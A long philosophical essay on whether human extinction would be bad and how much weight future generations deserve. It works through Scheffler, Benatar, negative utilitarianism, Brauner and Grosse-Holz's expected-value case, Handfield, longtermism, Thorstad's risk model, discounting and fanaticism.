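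The argument probably works best for people who made sacrifices specifically so that humanity would continue. Petrov and Arkhipov risked punishment to help prevent a nuclear war, and a generation that started such a war for no good reason would treat what they did with contempt. More people may make sacrifices like this in future. Kaczmarek and Beard suggest that the thought of wonderful future lives can inspire people to make sacrifices for them, even if it gives nobody a duty to do so. People who made those sacrifices could then have a complaint if humanity threw the future away.

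### Scheffler on why the living need successors

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. He argues that it matters to people far more than they realize, and that many things they value depend on it.

In Scheffler's doomsday case, you know that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks most people would be horrified. He expects few to say it doesn't matter because they won't be there, and he doubts that many would weigh the lost joy against the wars and torture that would no longer happen. Much of what people had been doing would also come to seem less worthwhile. Cancer research, for example, may not succeed for decades, and its point is to help large numbers of people over a long time. Scientists happily do this work knowing they may die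 before it succeeds, but they would have much less reason to continue if everyone else were going to die soon after them.

Part of the horror comes from the early deaths of children and friends. Scheffler removes this part by turning to P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which nobody has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Everyone can live a normal lifespan, and humanity will end when the last of them dies. Suicide increases and people lose interest even in sex, so the British government opens "national porn shops" in case fertility returns.

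Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities and stop seeing reasons to pursue them, which he calls the afterlife conjecture. He concludes that our selfishness has surprising limits, because in some ways the birth of strangers matters more to us than our own survival. We don't regard it as a catastrophe that everyone now alive will be dead before very long, but we would regard the absence of a next generation as one. One could object that James's characters are upset because they had expected humanity to continue, whereas we have always known that we will die. Scheffler replies that people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would probably lose confidence in what they did too.

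Scheffler may be right, but he admits that he is speculating, and a novel is weak evidence about what people would do. Nurses would still have patients, and friends would still have things to talk about. Some people might even value their work and friendships more in the last decades. But the conjecture requires only that many activities lose their value, and scientific research, political reform and bringing up children already make up a large part of many lives.

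If the conjecture is true, people now alive have a complaint against anyone who makes humanity infertile, because doing so destroys the point of much of what they do. This complaint is wider than the one about trauma because, as Scheffler stresses, people care about more than their own experiences. A researcher who dies without learning that nobody will ever use her cure has still failed at what she was trying to do, so even an extinction that nobody noticed could thwart the living. But the complaint disappears in the version of Glover's story in which the last generation has dropped every project that would outlast it.

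This concern seems to fade as extinction moves further into the future. The cancer researcher needs patients in the next century or two, but hardly anything she does would lose its point if humanity died out in a million years. Scheffler says that human life will end eventually, and this has not stopped him from doing philosophy. Westerink (2020), in *Motivating future-oriented actions*, suggests that how much of a future people need depends on how similar later generations are to them. If so, descendants who differ greatly from us might contribute little to the meaning of our present work.

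Scheffler's argument gives people a strong reason to want humanity to outlast them, but much less reason to want it to last as long as possible. One could try to extend the argument one generation at a time, since we want the next generation to have worthwhile lives, they will need successors for that, and so will those successors. But some generation has to be the last, however long humanity survives. Delaying the end may be good for those who would otherwise have been last, but a later generation will then be in their position.

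### Complaints on behalf of animals

Dogs and babies can't reject a principle, but someone else can object on their behalf. The human complaint that extends most easily to animals is the one about pain and early death. A nuclear war would burn and starve animals as well as people, and an animal that can suffer has the same kind of interest in avoiding this as we do. Even if humanity ended peacefully because people stopped having children, the end could be cruel to animals if the last people left cows in their sheds and dogs in locked houses.

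Animals can suffer psychologically too. A dog may grieve for its owner, but as far as anyone knows, it can't dread the end of its species. So Scheffler's argument has little bearing on animals' own lives, since a heron doesn't need future herons to find fishing worthwhile. A conservationist who has spent thirty years protecting a heron colony does have a complaint if someone destroys it, but that complaint is her own, not the herons'.

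The Unfinished Business Account does not cover animals well either. It applies to someone who judges that a sacrifice will enable another to achieve a greater good. The monkeys on which scientists tested vaccines made no such judgement, because people imposed the sacrifice on them. If the monkeys have a complaint, it is about what people did to them and doesn't depend on whether humanity survives.

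Beard and Kaczmarek's argument about possible people extends to animals. If a good life is good for the person who would live it, the same is true for an otter. Beard and Kaczmarek would need some further reason to give only possible people a claim.

Animals could also have a complaint about human extinction that doesn't rely on anyone's claim to exist. If humans take Glover's drug, other animals will keep reproducing, perhaps until the Sun makes the Earth too hot for them. Those last animals will exist, and they will suffer from the heat. They might be different individuals from the animals that would have lived alongside humans, so the non-identity problem arises again, but an advocate for them could use Finneron-Burns's idea of a standpoint. Whichever animals are alive when the oceans begin to disappear will need someone to shield the planet, and humans won't be able to do that if they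 have chosen to go extinct.

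## Checking whether survival is worth securing

The last animals on an overheating Earth need a protector only if longer survival would be good for them. If most of their lives contain more misery than pleasure, shielding the planet would prolong the misery. The same doubt applies to people. The Argument from Additional Lives relies on the forecast that future lives will on the whole be worth living, and Frick's argument would be much less attractive if humanity could last only by producing people with wretched lives. Some philosophers reject the forecast, and others think survival would be bad even if the forecast is correct.

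### Benatar's asymmetry

The philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence always harms the person who does so. He compares the pains and pleasures of a life with their absence if that life is never lived. He concludes that "it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people", and he says the same of all conscious life.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
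|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, illustrates Benatar's argument with a man called Csaba, who would feel pure bliss, worth 5, in the first period of his life and only mild suffering, worth −1, in the second. On Benatar's view, never existing would have been better for Csaba, even though most people would call his life good. The suffering counts against his life because its absence would have been good even if he had never existed to feel relieved. The bliss doesn't count in favour of his life because nobody would have missed it if he had never existed. Since every real life includes some pain, Benatar's argument implies that never existing would have been better for everyone.

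Benatar defends the asymmetry partly because it explains why people think it is wrong to create a miserable child but not wrong to decline to create a happy one. Frick's comparison with promises explains the same judgements without implying that Csaba's life harms him, so these judgements give Benatar little support.

There is also a gap in Benatar's move from the claim that Csaba's life is worse than never existing in one respect, and no better in the other, to the claim that it is worse overall. Frick rejected a similar step in his reply to Broome, and Mogensen thinks the same kind of reasoning exposes a flaw here. Suppose Csaba could instead have had a life with one faint pleasure and no pain. On Benatar's premises, that life is no worse for him than never existing, because it contains nothing bad. His life of bliss and mild suffering is surely better for him than the faint one. If it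 were worse than never existing, the faint life would have to be worse than never existing too, which contradicts the premises. Benatar could deny that great bliss ever makes up for mild pain, but people often accept small pains for large pleasures, and they don't seem to be making a mistake.

Benatar also claims that most lives go worse than the people living them believe, which could be true even if the asymmetry is false. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* collects evidence, most of which suggests otherwise. When researchers asked Americans at random moments how happy they were, the average answer was 65 out of 100. Suicide accounts for only 1.7% of deaths in the United States. But people may exaggerate their happiness, and someone can stay alive out of fear or for their children's sake.

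Other philosophers have tried to reach Benatar's conclusion from McMahan's asymmetry, read as the claim that miserable lives make the world worse but happy lives don't make it better. Since any long future will include some miserable people, the last generation would then seem to improve the world by having no children. Mogensen's counterexample starts with one person at welfare level 5 and adds two people at level 1. This isn't worse, because both new lives are worth living. Lowering one newcomer to −1 and raising the other to 5 looks like an improvement, so the result is not worse than the original world, although it contains a miserable life. But if adding happy lives is neutral in a way that can cancel out the badness of misery, it may also cancel out the final value that Frick finds in humanity, and then we couldn't say that survival makes the world better.

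### Giving priority to suffering

Negative utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the least suffering. Ninian Smart objected in 1958 that, on this view, someone with a weapon that could kill every human instantly and painlessly ought to use it, since everyone who lives on will suffer at least a little. Mogensen points out that animals would go on suffering without us, so the view supports ending all sentient life but does not clearly support ending humanity alone. Karl Popper's remarks inspired negative utilitarianism, but he later disowned this reading of them, and few philosophers now accept the view. Its supporters don't generally work towards extinction. Qureshi explains in the 80,000 Hours interview that they think it far more important to prevent a future in which someone deliberately causes suffering on a cosmic scale.

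A less extreme view allows happiness to outweigh most suffering but not the worst. In Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, everyone's happiness depends on the misery of one child, and a few citizens leave when they find out. Someone who sympathizes with them may think some suffering is so terrible that no number of good lives could make up for it. Philosophers call this view lexical threshold negative utilitarianism.

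Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that one can reach this view from two premises that many people would accept, along with some technical assumptions:

1. Some population of people in constant agony would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living, such as lives spent in a stupor with an occasional irritating buzz.
2. However many wonderful lives we add to the world, the result is worse if enough lives that are only just not worth living come with them.

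The first premise implies that the agony is worse than all of the buzzing lives combined. The second implies that enough of the buzzing lives outweigh any number of wonderful ones. The agony therefore outweighs any number of wonderful lives. The philosopher Roger Crisp has some sympathy with the further conclusion that all sentient life should end, since a long future will probably include more lives of such agony.

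Someone who rejects the first premise has to say that enough faint buzzing is worse than torture. Rejecting the second may be easier. Many people who deny the repugnant conclusion think that a few wonderful lives are better than any number of barely good ones. If they also think that enough barely good lives can make up for any number of barely bad ones, then they must accept that wonderful lives can too. One could also accept the threshold but set it so high that nobody will ever suffer that badly. This looks like wishful thinking, since people have already died under torture, and any threshold worth having would seem to include them.

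The Center for Reducing Suffering, which gives special weight to preventing suffering, replies to Mogensen that the threshold view need not make extinction desirable overall. The view is only part of a theory about which populations are better, so its supporters can combine it with other principles.

### How much extra weight suffering needs

Views that give suffering some extra weight are easier to test with numbers. Suppose that 90% of future lives are worth +1 each, that the other 10% are worth −1, and that suffering counts *w* times as much as happiness. The average value of a life is then 0.9 − 0.1*w*. If suffering has no extra weight (*w* = 1), the average is 0.8, so survival is good. At *w* = 9 the average is zero, and above that survival is bad. A longer future doesn't change the sign, so at *w* = 10 a future a thousand times as long is a thousand times as bad.

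The result depends at least as much on how common and how severe the misery is. If only 1% of lives are bad, survival is bad only if *w* exceeds 99. But if 10% of lives are bad and each is worth −10, the average is 0.9 − *w*, so the future is slightly bad even when suffering gets no extra weight (*w* = 1).

Wild animals can change the answer completely, because there are so many of them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite estimates that for every human there are about 10,000 vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. If we count only the vertebrates, and count each one's life for a thousandth as much as a person's, 10,000 of them count as much as ten people. If humans settled other planets and took animals in this proportion, the sum would include, for each settler, vertebrates that count as much as ten people.

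On Earth, by contrast, humans have mostly reduced wild animal populations by taking over their habitats, and those populations would probably grow if we died out. In the last two rows of the table, each human displaces animals that together would count as much as two people.

| Case | Animals with good lives | Sum per human | When survival is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | not counted | 0.9 − 0.1*w* | *w* above 9 |
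| Settlers bring animals | 60% | 6.9 − 4.1*w* | *w* above about 1.7 |
| Settlers bring animals | 40% | 4.9 − 6.1*w* | *w* above about 0.8 |
| Humans displace animals on Earth | 40% | 0.1 + 1.1*w* | never |
| Humans displace animals on Earth | 80% | −0.7 + 0.3*w* | *w* below about 2.3 |

Someone who thinks nature contains more suffering than happiness has a reason to want humans to stay on Earth and a reason to stop them from taking wildlife elsewhere, while someone who thinks most wild animals flourish should draw the opposite conclusions. Nobody knows which view is right. In the interview, Mogensen mentions Yew-Kwang Ng and Brian Tomasik, who think suffering predominates, and Heather Browning and Walter Veit, who argue that wild animals are on balance well off. Many small species produce huge numbers of young that soon die, often painfully, but it is unclear how much a newly hatched fish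 can feel.

The weight given to each animal is just as uncertain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a model of space settlement and found that the total was positive if they weighted animals by their number of neurons, but negative if they used the square root of that number. An animal with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person counts for a ten-thousandth of a person on the first method and a hundredth on the second. There is little reason to prefer one method over the other, so we can't tell from the model whether such a future would be good.

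Farmed animals are a simpler case, because most of them exist only because people breed them. By Brauner and Grosse-Holz's figures, there are three or four farmed land animals and about thirteen farmed fish for every human, and 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, mostly in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living. Paul Taylor wrote that the rest of the living world would probably greet our extinction with "a hearty 'Good riddance!'", and caged hens would have more reason than most living things to welcome it.

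### Why Mogensen still favours survival

Mogensen still suspects that extinction would be very bad. Qureshi and Wiblin summarize his position as staying committed to humanity's survival while taking the arguments against it seriously. He thinks those arguments should make people less certain, though he doesn't say by how much.

He doubts that our treatment of animals will necessarily continue. Slavery was once common, and its near-universal prohibition came rather suddenly and late in human history, so a similar change could end factory farming. The long-run future is also hard to predict. Some causes of human extinction would also kill wild animals. A large asteroid would kill many of them, and an AI system that converted the planet into factories would leave none. If the harm we do to animals justified any kind of extinction, it would probably be a voluntary one.

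The last point is an objection to the view that wild animals have good lives and humans spoil them. It won't persuade someone who believes most wild animals would be better off never existing, because that person might count the end of wildlife as an advantage. The hope for moral progress applies more widely, but factory farming has spread despite decades of criticism. Mogensen gives good reasons not to be confident that survival is bad. He gives less support for his claim that extinction would be terrible, so people who agree with that claim probably also need one of the earlier arguments for survival.

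### The expected-value case for survival

Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a more positive case. They ask whether efforts to reduce the risk of extinction do good on average, across all the futures that might follow. They assume that events billions of years from now matter morally, that we should aim at whatever we would want after ideal reflection, and that actions should be judged by their consequences. For most of the argument, they also add up welfare as the total view does. On these assumptions, nearly all the expected value or disvalue lies in futures where humans or their successors settle space, because those futures contain far more beings than the rest.

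Since extrapolating from today's world gave no clear answer, Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider what powerful future agents might want. Such agents might share the values we would have on reflection, want things we are indifferent to, or want exactly what we think is bad. The last is much less likely than the other two, because even a machine that only wanted to make paperclips would have no particular wish to make anyone unhappy. Good futures would therefore contain agents who devote enormous resources to producing happiness, while hardly anyone in bad futures would put comparable effort into producing misery. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the good futures probably contain more value than the bad ones contain disvalue.

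But people can cause misery without wanting it. The people who designed factory farms wanted cheap meat and had no wish to hurt hens. A spacefaring civilization might use animals, or sentient digital minds made to do particular jobs, in numbers far greater than the population in charge. Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope that even a little concern for these beings would help them a great deal. Most people today express some concern for farmed animals, but so far it hasn't helped those animals much.

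Brauner and Grosse-Holz doubt the strength of the argument that we should keep humanity going in any case because our descendants will know more and can decide not to settle space if it would be bad. They illustrate the problem with invented numbers. Suppose that either good or indifferent agents will control the future, and that the correct moral view either gives priority to preventing bad things or gives equal weight to good ones. If preventing bad things has priority, settlement is worth −10 with good agents and −100 with indifferent ones. If good things have equal weight, it is worth 100 and −5. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average is −3.75. Good agents who discovered that settlement was bad would stay at home, turning the −10 into 0, but this raises the average only to −1.25, because the indifferent agents, who would cause most of the harm, would settle anyway.

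If humans went extinct, another species that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrials, or an uncontrolled AI system might settle the planets we would have settled. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such agents to share fewer of the values we would reach on reflection than human descendants would. Someone pessimistic about a human future should therefore be even more pessimistic about a future shaped by these agents, which makes extinction less attractive.

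The case for reducing extinction risk also includes its side effects. Better defences against pandemics and nuclear war would prevent many disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity. Such disasters could leave the survivors with worse values and more dangerous rivalries. By a rough estimate, preventing them does about half as much long-term good as preventing extinction.

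Giving much more weight to suffering would overturn the result by making space settlement bad in expectation, at least if the universe otherwise contains no suffering. So would good evidence that indifferent agents are likely to control the future and that their servants and livestock will suffer. Someone whose values, even after reflection, are very unlike most people's also has less reason to trust future decision-makers. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the usual efforts to reduce extinction risk would look roughly neutral to someone who gives suffering great weight, has unusual values and doesn't expect to change them. But their judgment relies heavily on side effects of those efforts, such as peace and cooperation. It therefore gives pessimists a reason to support arms control but doesn't show that they should want humanity to survive.

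### Handfield on why impartial reasons reverse

Even if survival is good now, it may not stay good. In *A good exit*, Handfield notes that humanity will end at some point, so we can only choose between an earlier and a later extinction. He argues that the strongest reasons for delay come from the attachments of the last few generations, and that the impartial reasons will eventually favour ending sooner.

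Handfield writes the well-being of generation *i* as *wᵢ*(*n*) = *pᵢ* + *sᵢ*(*n*), where *n* is the total number of generations. The private goods, *pᵢ*, are those the generation produces and enjoys itself. The shared goods, *sᵢ*(*n*), depend on later people continuing its projects, as in Scheffler's example of cancer research, so a generation is better off if it has successors who carry on its work.

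Some generation has to be the last and lose these goods, but any generation that would otherwise be last can avoid the loss by having children. The children can't object that they would have been better off if their parents had not had them, because they would then never have existed (the non-identity problem). These reasons therefore always favour one more generation.

The impartial reasons depend on how well off that generation would be. Handfield assumes that it is better for a population to exist if everyone in it is sufficiently well off, and worse if everyone is sufficiently badly off. Suppose the present generation has private goods worth 4 and would gain shared goods worth 3 from having successors. Those successors would live on a dying planet with private goods worth −10, and nobody would follow them. By having children, the present generation raises its own well-being from 4 to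 7 but lowers the total from 4 to −3. Handfield calls this a tragic conflict. He adds that if creating such wretched people also harms them, the ban on harming innocent people for one's own benefit may require extinction.

Handfield thinks this conflict is almost certain to arise if humanity lasts long enough, because the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable and the universe will eventually run short of usable energy. It arises only when all later generations will probably have terrible lives. Twenty bad generations followed by a recovery wouldn't be enough, so neither climate change nor the threat of nuclear war justifies stopping now. He also considers the opposite conflict, in which our descendants would be happy but their culture would be so hateful to us that we would rather have no descendants. He finds this less plausible, since people that different might hardly count as our cultural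 descendants.

Cohen's idea of cherishing existing things gives people another reason to continue. Handfield replies that this reason doesn't become much stronger with time, while the reasons to stop grow as conditions get worse. His reply is persuasive if the end is miserable, but a small population with plenty of stored energy might live well until very near the end, and careful planning could leave its last members comfortable. Handfield's own argument requires people to look for better conditions before they consider extinction. He does show that a duty to prolong humanity for as long as physically possible would probably go too far. He also warns that people who want successors for their own projects may refuse to see that it is time to stop.

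### Who may act on the judgement that survival is bad

Someone who concludes that the future will contain too much misery to be worth securing might stop giving money to asteroid research, decide not to have children, or try to persuade others to do the same. That conclusion does not permit them to kill anyone. The philosopher Simon Knutsson, who has defended the idea that an empty world might be better, thinks it is acceptable to argue that people should stop having children but says that nobody should advocate or use violence.

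Rights explain much of the difference. People keep their right to life and their right to decide whether to have children, whatever effect their extinction would have on the total. An outcome can be better even if nobody is permitted to bring it about. For example, it might be better if a cruel, healthy man died in his sleep, but his neighbours would still have no right to smother him.

Consent removes many of these objections. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes a world where everyone strongly prefers not to have children and is no worse off for it. They die out without anyone using force or frustrating anyone's wishes. The group uses this case to question whether creating happy people matters for its own sake. Even if it doesn't, the case doesn't support imposing extinction on billions of people who object. Animals can't consent, so a unanimous human vote to end all sentient life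 would still lack their agreement.

Uncertainty is a further reason for restraint. Whether the sum above is positive or negative depends on how much hens suffer, how neurons relate to experience and what people will want in a million years. If it is a mistake to let humanity continue, later people may still be able to stop, but nobody would be left to correct a mistaken decision to end it. This difference isn't decisive, because a cruel regime could also become impossible to remove. Individuals still have a strong reason to distrust their own calculations, especially when an error would kill other people.

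### When Frick's reason lapses

Frick's reason for humanity to continue depends on the capacities that give humanity its final value, so it no longer applies if those capacities are permanently lost. If Finneron-Burns's virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason, people might still be cheerful and have children, but Frick's argument would no longer give them, or anyone watching over them, a reason to keep the population going.

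If the capacities remain but new people could only have miserable lives, there is still a reason to secure survival, but the reason against creating those people is stronger. Frick's comparison with promises counts strongly against creating people who would be miserable, and the value of humanity's history and art doesn't seem enough to justify creating a whole generation of them. Mogensen similarly suggests that people who accept McMahan's asymmetry can still think survival is for the best, as long as there aren't too many future lives that are not worth living.

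Neither of them says how many would be too many. If one child in ten will be miserable and nobody can tell which in advance, parents can't choose to have only the other nine. The problem is harder still if the next three centuries will be terrible and the following million years good. Humanity can reach the good years only if people have children during the bad ones, and those children could fairly object that their parents used them for the sake of later generations.

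## Weighing the duty against present claims

Securing a longer future might harm people alive now as well as children born in bad centuries. If a government spends a billion dollars on asteroid telescopes, it can't spend it on mosquito nets, and some children who would have slept under those nets will die of malaria. An agent that has decided survival is worth securing still has to decide how much it may take from people alive now.

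### Weak and strong longtermism

Longtermists think that the living should do far more for the distant future than they do now. Weak longtermism holds that improving the long-term future is one of the key moral priorities of our time, and strong longtermism holds that it is the key priority. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) set out the usual argument, which has three premises: people's well-being matters no less because they will live later, there may be a vast number of later people, and some of what we can do now will predictably affect how well they live, or whether they live at all. If these premises hold, anyone who accepts a duty to do good for others has a weighty reason to do some of those things.

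Someone can accept all this and still think that other priorities matter more. Strong longtermism therefore depends on a comparison between benefits to the near and far future, which Greaves and MacAskill (2021) attempt in *The case for strong longtermism*. They claim that in the most important decisions agents face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future (roughly a hundred years from now onward), and does much more good then than in the near future.

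In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use mosquito nets as their benchmark, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with the number of future lives that $100 would add on average if spent on preventing a catastrophe. The result depends on how many future people they expect. They think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, because even a 0.01% chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10³² people to the average. They also repeat the comparison with 10¹⁸, and with 10¹⁴, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth.

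| Lives saved or added per $100, or the equivalent | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito nets (near future only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the lowest estimate, the nets do more good than asteroid detection and slightly more than pandemic preparation, but less than the work on AI. The AI figures are also the least certain, because Greaves and MacAskill had no hard evidence on what such work achieves. They assumed at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and supposed that a billion well-spent dollars would remove 1% of that risk.

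### What justice between generations asks for

Philosophers who write about justice between generations usually ask for less. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing which generation they belonged to. He thought they would agree on a rule of just savings, under which each generation preserves the culture and just institutions it inherited and sets aside some capital for the next, including knowledge and skills as well as machinery. Poor generations save less than rich ones. Once just institutions are firmly established, a society needs to save only enough to maintain them, because the purpose of saving is to make justice possible rather than to make later generations richer.

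Other theories require each generation to make sure that later people have at least what they need for a decent life, such as food, safety and schooling. Theories of sustainability usually require us to leave later people able to live about as well as we do. Their supporters disagree about whether new factories and medicines can make up for lost forests and fish.

All three approaches mostly assume that there will be later people. Glover's last generation could spend its capital, exhaust the soil and let its universities close without leaving any successor an unfair share or less than the minimum. Schmidt and Barrett find the same limit in duties of justice that we owe to particular people.

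They also consider a duty to promote justice that we don't owe to anyone in particular, but two ways of reading it have unattractive results. If it means preventing injustice, human extinction would fulfil it completely, since an empty world has no injustice. If it means producing as much justice as possible, a large country would seem more just than an equally well-governed small one, simply because more people live there.

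Longtermism is concerned with whether there will be later generations at all, which these theories of justice mostly leave out. Justice can still support some of the same policies. For example, a pandemic severe enough to threaten humanity would kill many people alive today, and the poor would probably suffer most.

### Thorstad's model

Many longtermists also believe that the risk of extinction is high, and think this makes reducing it more urgent. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that a high risk usually doesn't make reducing it more urgent, and may make it less so. He begins with a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord.

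Suppose that each century of human life is worth *v* and that each carries the same risk *r* of extinction, which destroys the value of that century and all later ones. The chance of getting through *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ. The expected value of the future is therefore

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 4*v*. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999*v*.

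Now suppose that an agent can remove this century's risk entirely but can't change any later risk. We are then certain to get *v* from this century, and the sum becomes *v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + …, which equals *v*/*r*. The agent has added *v*/*r* − *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*, whatever *r* is. With a risk of 20%, the agent raises the chance of surviving this century by 20 percentage points, but a world that survives it is worth only 5*v*, because another catastrophe will probably follow before long. With a risk of 1%, the agent adds only one percentage point, but the surviving world is worth 100*v*, so the gain is again *v*.

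If the agent can instead remove only one percentage point of risk, its action is worth less when the risk is higher. The action adds 0.05*v* at 20% risk and 0.5*v* at 2% risk.

The model greatly changes Greaves and MacAskill's comparison. With ten billion lives a century and a constant 20% risk of extinction each century, the expected number of future people is 40 billion, which is 1/2,500 of their lowest estimate. With their other figures unchanged, $100 spent on AI safety would then save about 0.04 lives, not much more than the same money would save if spent on bed nets.

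The result is very different if risk soon falls. Suppose it is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. A world that survives this century is then worth 10,000*v*, of which this century provides *v* and all later ones 9,999*v*. Removing the 20% risk adds 2,000*v*. Thorstad uses the term "time of perils hypothesis" for the idea that risk is high now but will fall to a low level. The table shows how the value of removing this century's risk depends on when risk falls and how far. Its figures come from his formula and assume a 20% risk in each dangerous century.

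| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 3.6*v* | 1*v* |
| 0.1% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 28*v* | 1*v* |
| 0.01% | 2,000*v* | 1,600*v* | 269*v* | 1*v* |

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who has the same chance on every day of this year. If the first person survives the weekend, they will probably live a long life, so it makes sense to make large sacrifices to survive it. The second will almost certainly be dead by December even if they survive today, and would do better to enjoy their remaining time.

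A longtermist who thinks extinction risk is high now can give its prevention overriding priority only by also assuming that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Assuming that later centuries are more valuable doesn't remove this difficulty. If the risk is 20% in every century and *v* is the value of this century, removing this century's risk adds 5*v* when a century's value grows in proportion to its number, and 45*v* when it grows with the square of that number. If all centuries are equally valuable, even cutting the risk in every century by a tenth would add only about 0.56*v*.

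### Whether risk will fall

One of three reasons Thorstad examines for expecting existential risk to fall is Ord's hope that humanity will grow wiser and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that wider concern for others would help, but not nearly enough. Some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so if they cared about everyone instead of only their own citizens, they would care about at most twenty times as many people as before.

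The second reason comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend a larger share of their income on safety. Under some conditions, this drives the risk towards zero. But in the model, risk comes from consumption, while most people who think the risk is high attribute it to new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a device that pushes asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. And the model assumes that societies divide their spending well, which they haven't done so far.

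The third reason is space settlement. A settlement on Mars would protect humanity from an asteroid or a supervolcano on Earth, but Ord estimates the total natural risk this century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for all risks. An engineered virus could travel to Mars with the settlers. Thorstad leaves aside the further suggestion that advanced AI might put civilization under a single authority able to manage the risks.

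A longtermist can reply that we don't need to be confident that risk will fall. Suppose there is a 1% chance that removing this century's risk is worth 2,000*v* and a 99% chance that it is worth *v*. The average is about 21*v*, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case. Uncertainty about the level of a constant risk doesn't raise the average in this way, because the value is *v* at every level. This seems to be the best reply to Thorstad, since his arguments cast doubt on the time of perils hypothesis but don't show that its probability is close to zero. However, the reply makes the case for priority depend on a small chance of an enormous gain.

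### Discounting and medium longtermism

Someone who expects humanity to die out within a few thousand years can still care about everyone who lives before then. Schmidt and Barrett call this medium longtermism and contrast it with full longtermism, which is concerned with people millions or billions of years from now. They associate the medium view with the economist Tyler Cowen. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years, a 5% chance of lasting three thousand, and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting ten thousand. A benefit ten thousand years away should therefore count for very little in our plans, because there will probably be nobody to receive it.

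Discounting for the risk of extinction still treats later people as equally important, whereas economists who apply pure time preference give well-being less weight simply because it comes later. At 1% a year, one death today counts for as much as 145 deaths in 500 years, or about 21,000 deaths in a thousand years. Suppose we bury toxic waste that will leak in a thousand years, and we somehow know that people will be living above it. The discount for extinction would no longer apply, but pure time preference would still let us ignore almost all of the harm. Most philosophers find this indefensible. Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument, and cite a survey in which only 38% of economists who study discounting favoured a rate of zero.

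Economists also discount future money because they expect later people to be richer. An extra hundred dollars benefits a rich person less than a poor one, so this reason for discounting is also compatible with caring equally about everyone's well-being.

An agent deciding whether to fund pandemic defences can't discount for a fixed chance of extinction, because the defences are meant to lower that chance. The discount is more useful for comparing policies that have little effect on survival, such as different ways of storing waste.

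Medium longtermism relies on fewer disputed assumptions than full longtermism. Schmidt and Barrett argue that some institutions can improve people's lives over a few thousand years if humanity survives. They mention the United States Constitution, which still constrains what Americans can decide. People can support good institutions for this reason even if they are neutral about adding happy lives and do not believe that the risk of extinction will fall to almost nothing.

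### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Suppose you can save a thousand people for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people on average, so by ordinary expected-value reasoning you should take it. But if you do, the thousand people will die and almost certainly no one will be saved. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that such gambles are always better than the certain option once the prize is large enough.

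Fanaticism is surprisingly hard to avoid. Someone who can save a thousand lives for certain might exchange this for a 99% chance of saving ten thousand. Each further exchange lowers the chance by 1% of its current value and multiplies the number of lives by ten, so each looks like a good one. After about 2,750 exchanges, the chance of saving anyone is one in a trillion. To avoid this result, one must either refuse an exchange that multiplies the prize by ten and hardly changes the odds, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas use a similar sequence to argue that theories which avoid fanaticism are too timid.

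Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. But they estimate that spending a billion dollars on AI safety has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. People act on smaller chances when they wear a helmet for a 35-mile bicycle ride, which carries about a one in a million risk of death. A private donor giving $10,000 might reduce the risk of catastrophe by only one in ten billion. Schmidt and Barrett therefore suggest that longtermism is easier to defend for institutions than for individuals.

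The comparison with cycling only partly answers the objection. It shows that a government could have a reasonable chance of preventing a catastrophe this century. But a helmet protects a life that will probably continue for decades. For anyone who thinks risk will probably remain high, most of the value of preventing a catastrophe comes from the small chance that humanity would then last for millions of years.

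### How much morality can demand

Greaves and MacAskill think the size of the stakes matters even to people who reject the view that we must always produce the best outcome. In their view, a person ought to choose an option close to the best when a great deal is at stake, the choice doesn't seriously violate anyone's rights, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They think decisions about where to give money and what career to follow meet these conditions. People who already plan to give away a tenth of their income lose little by choosing a different charity.

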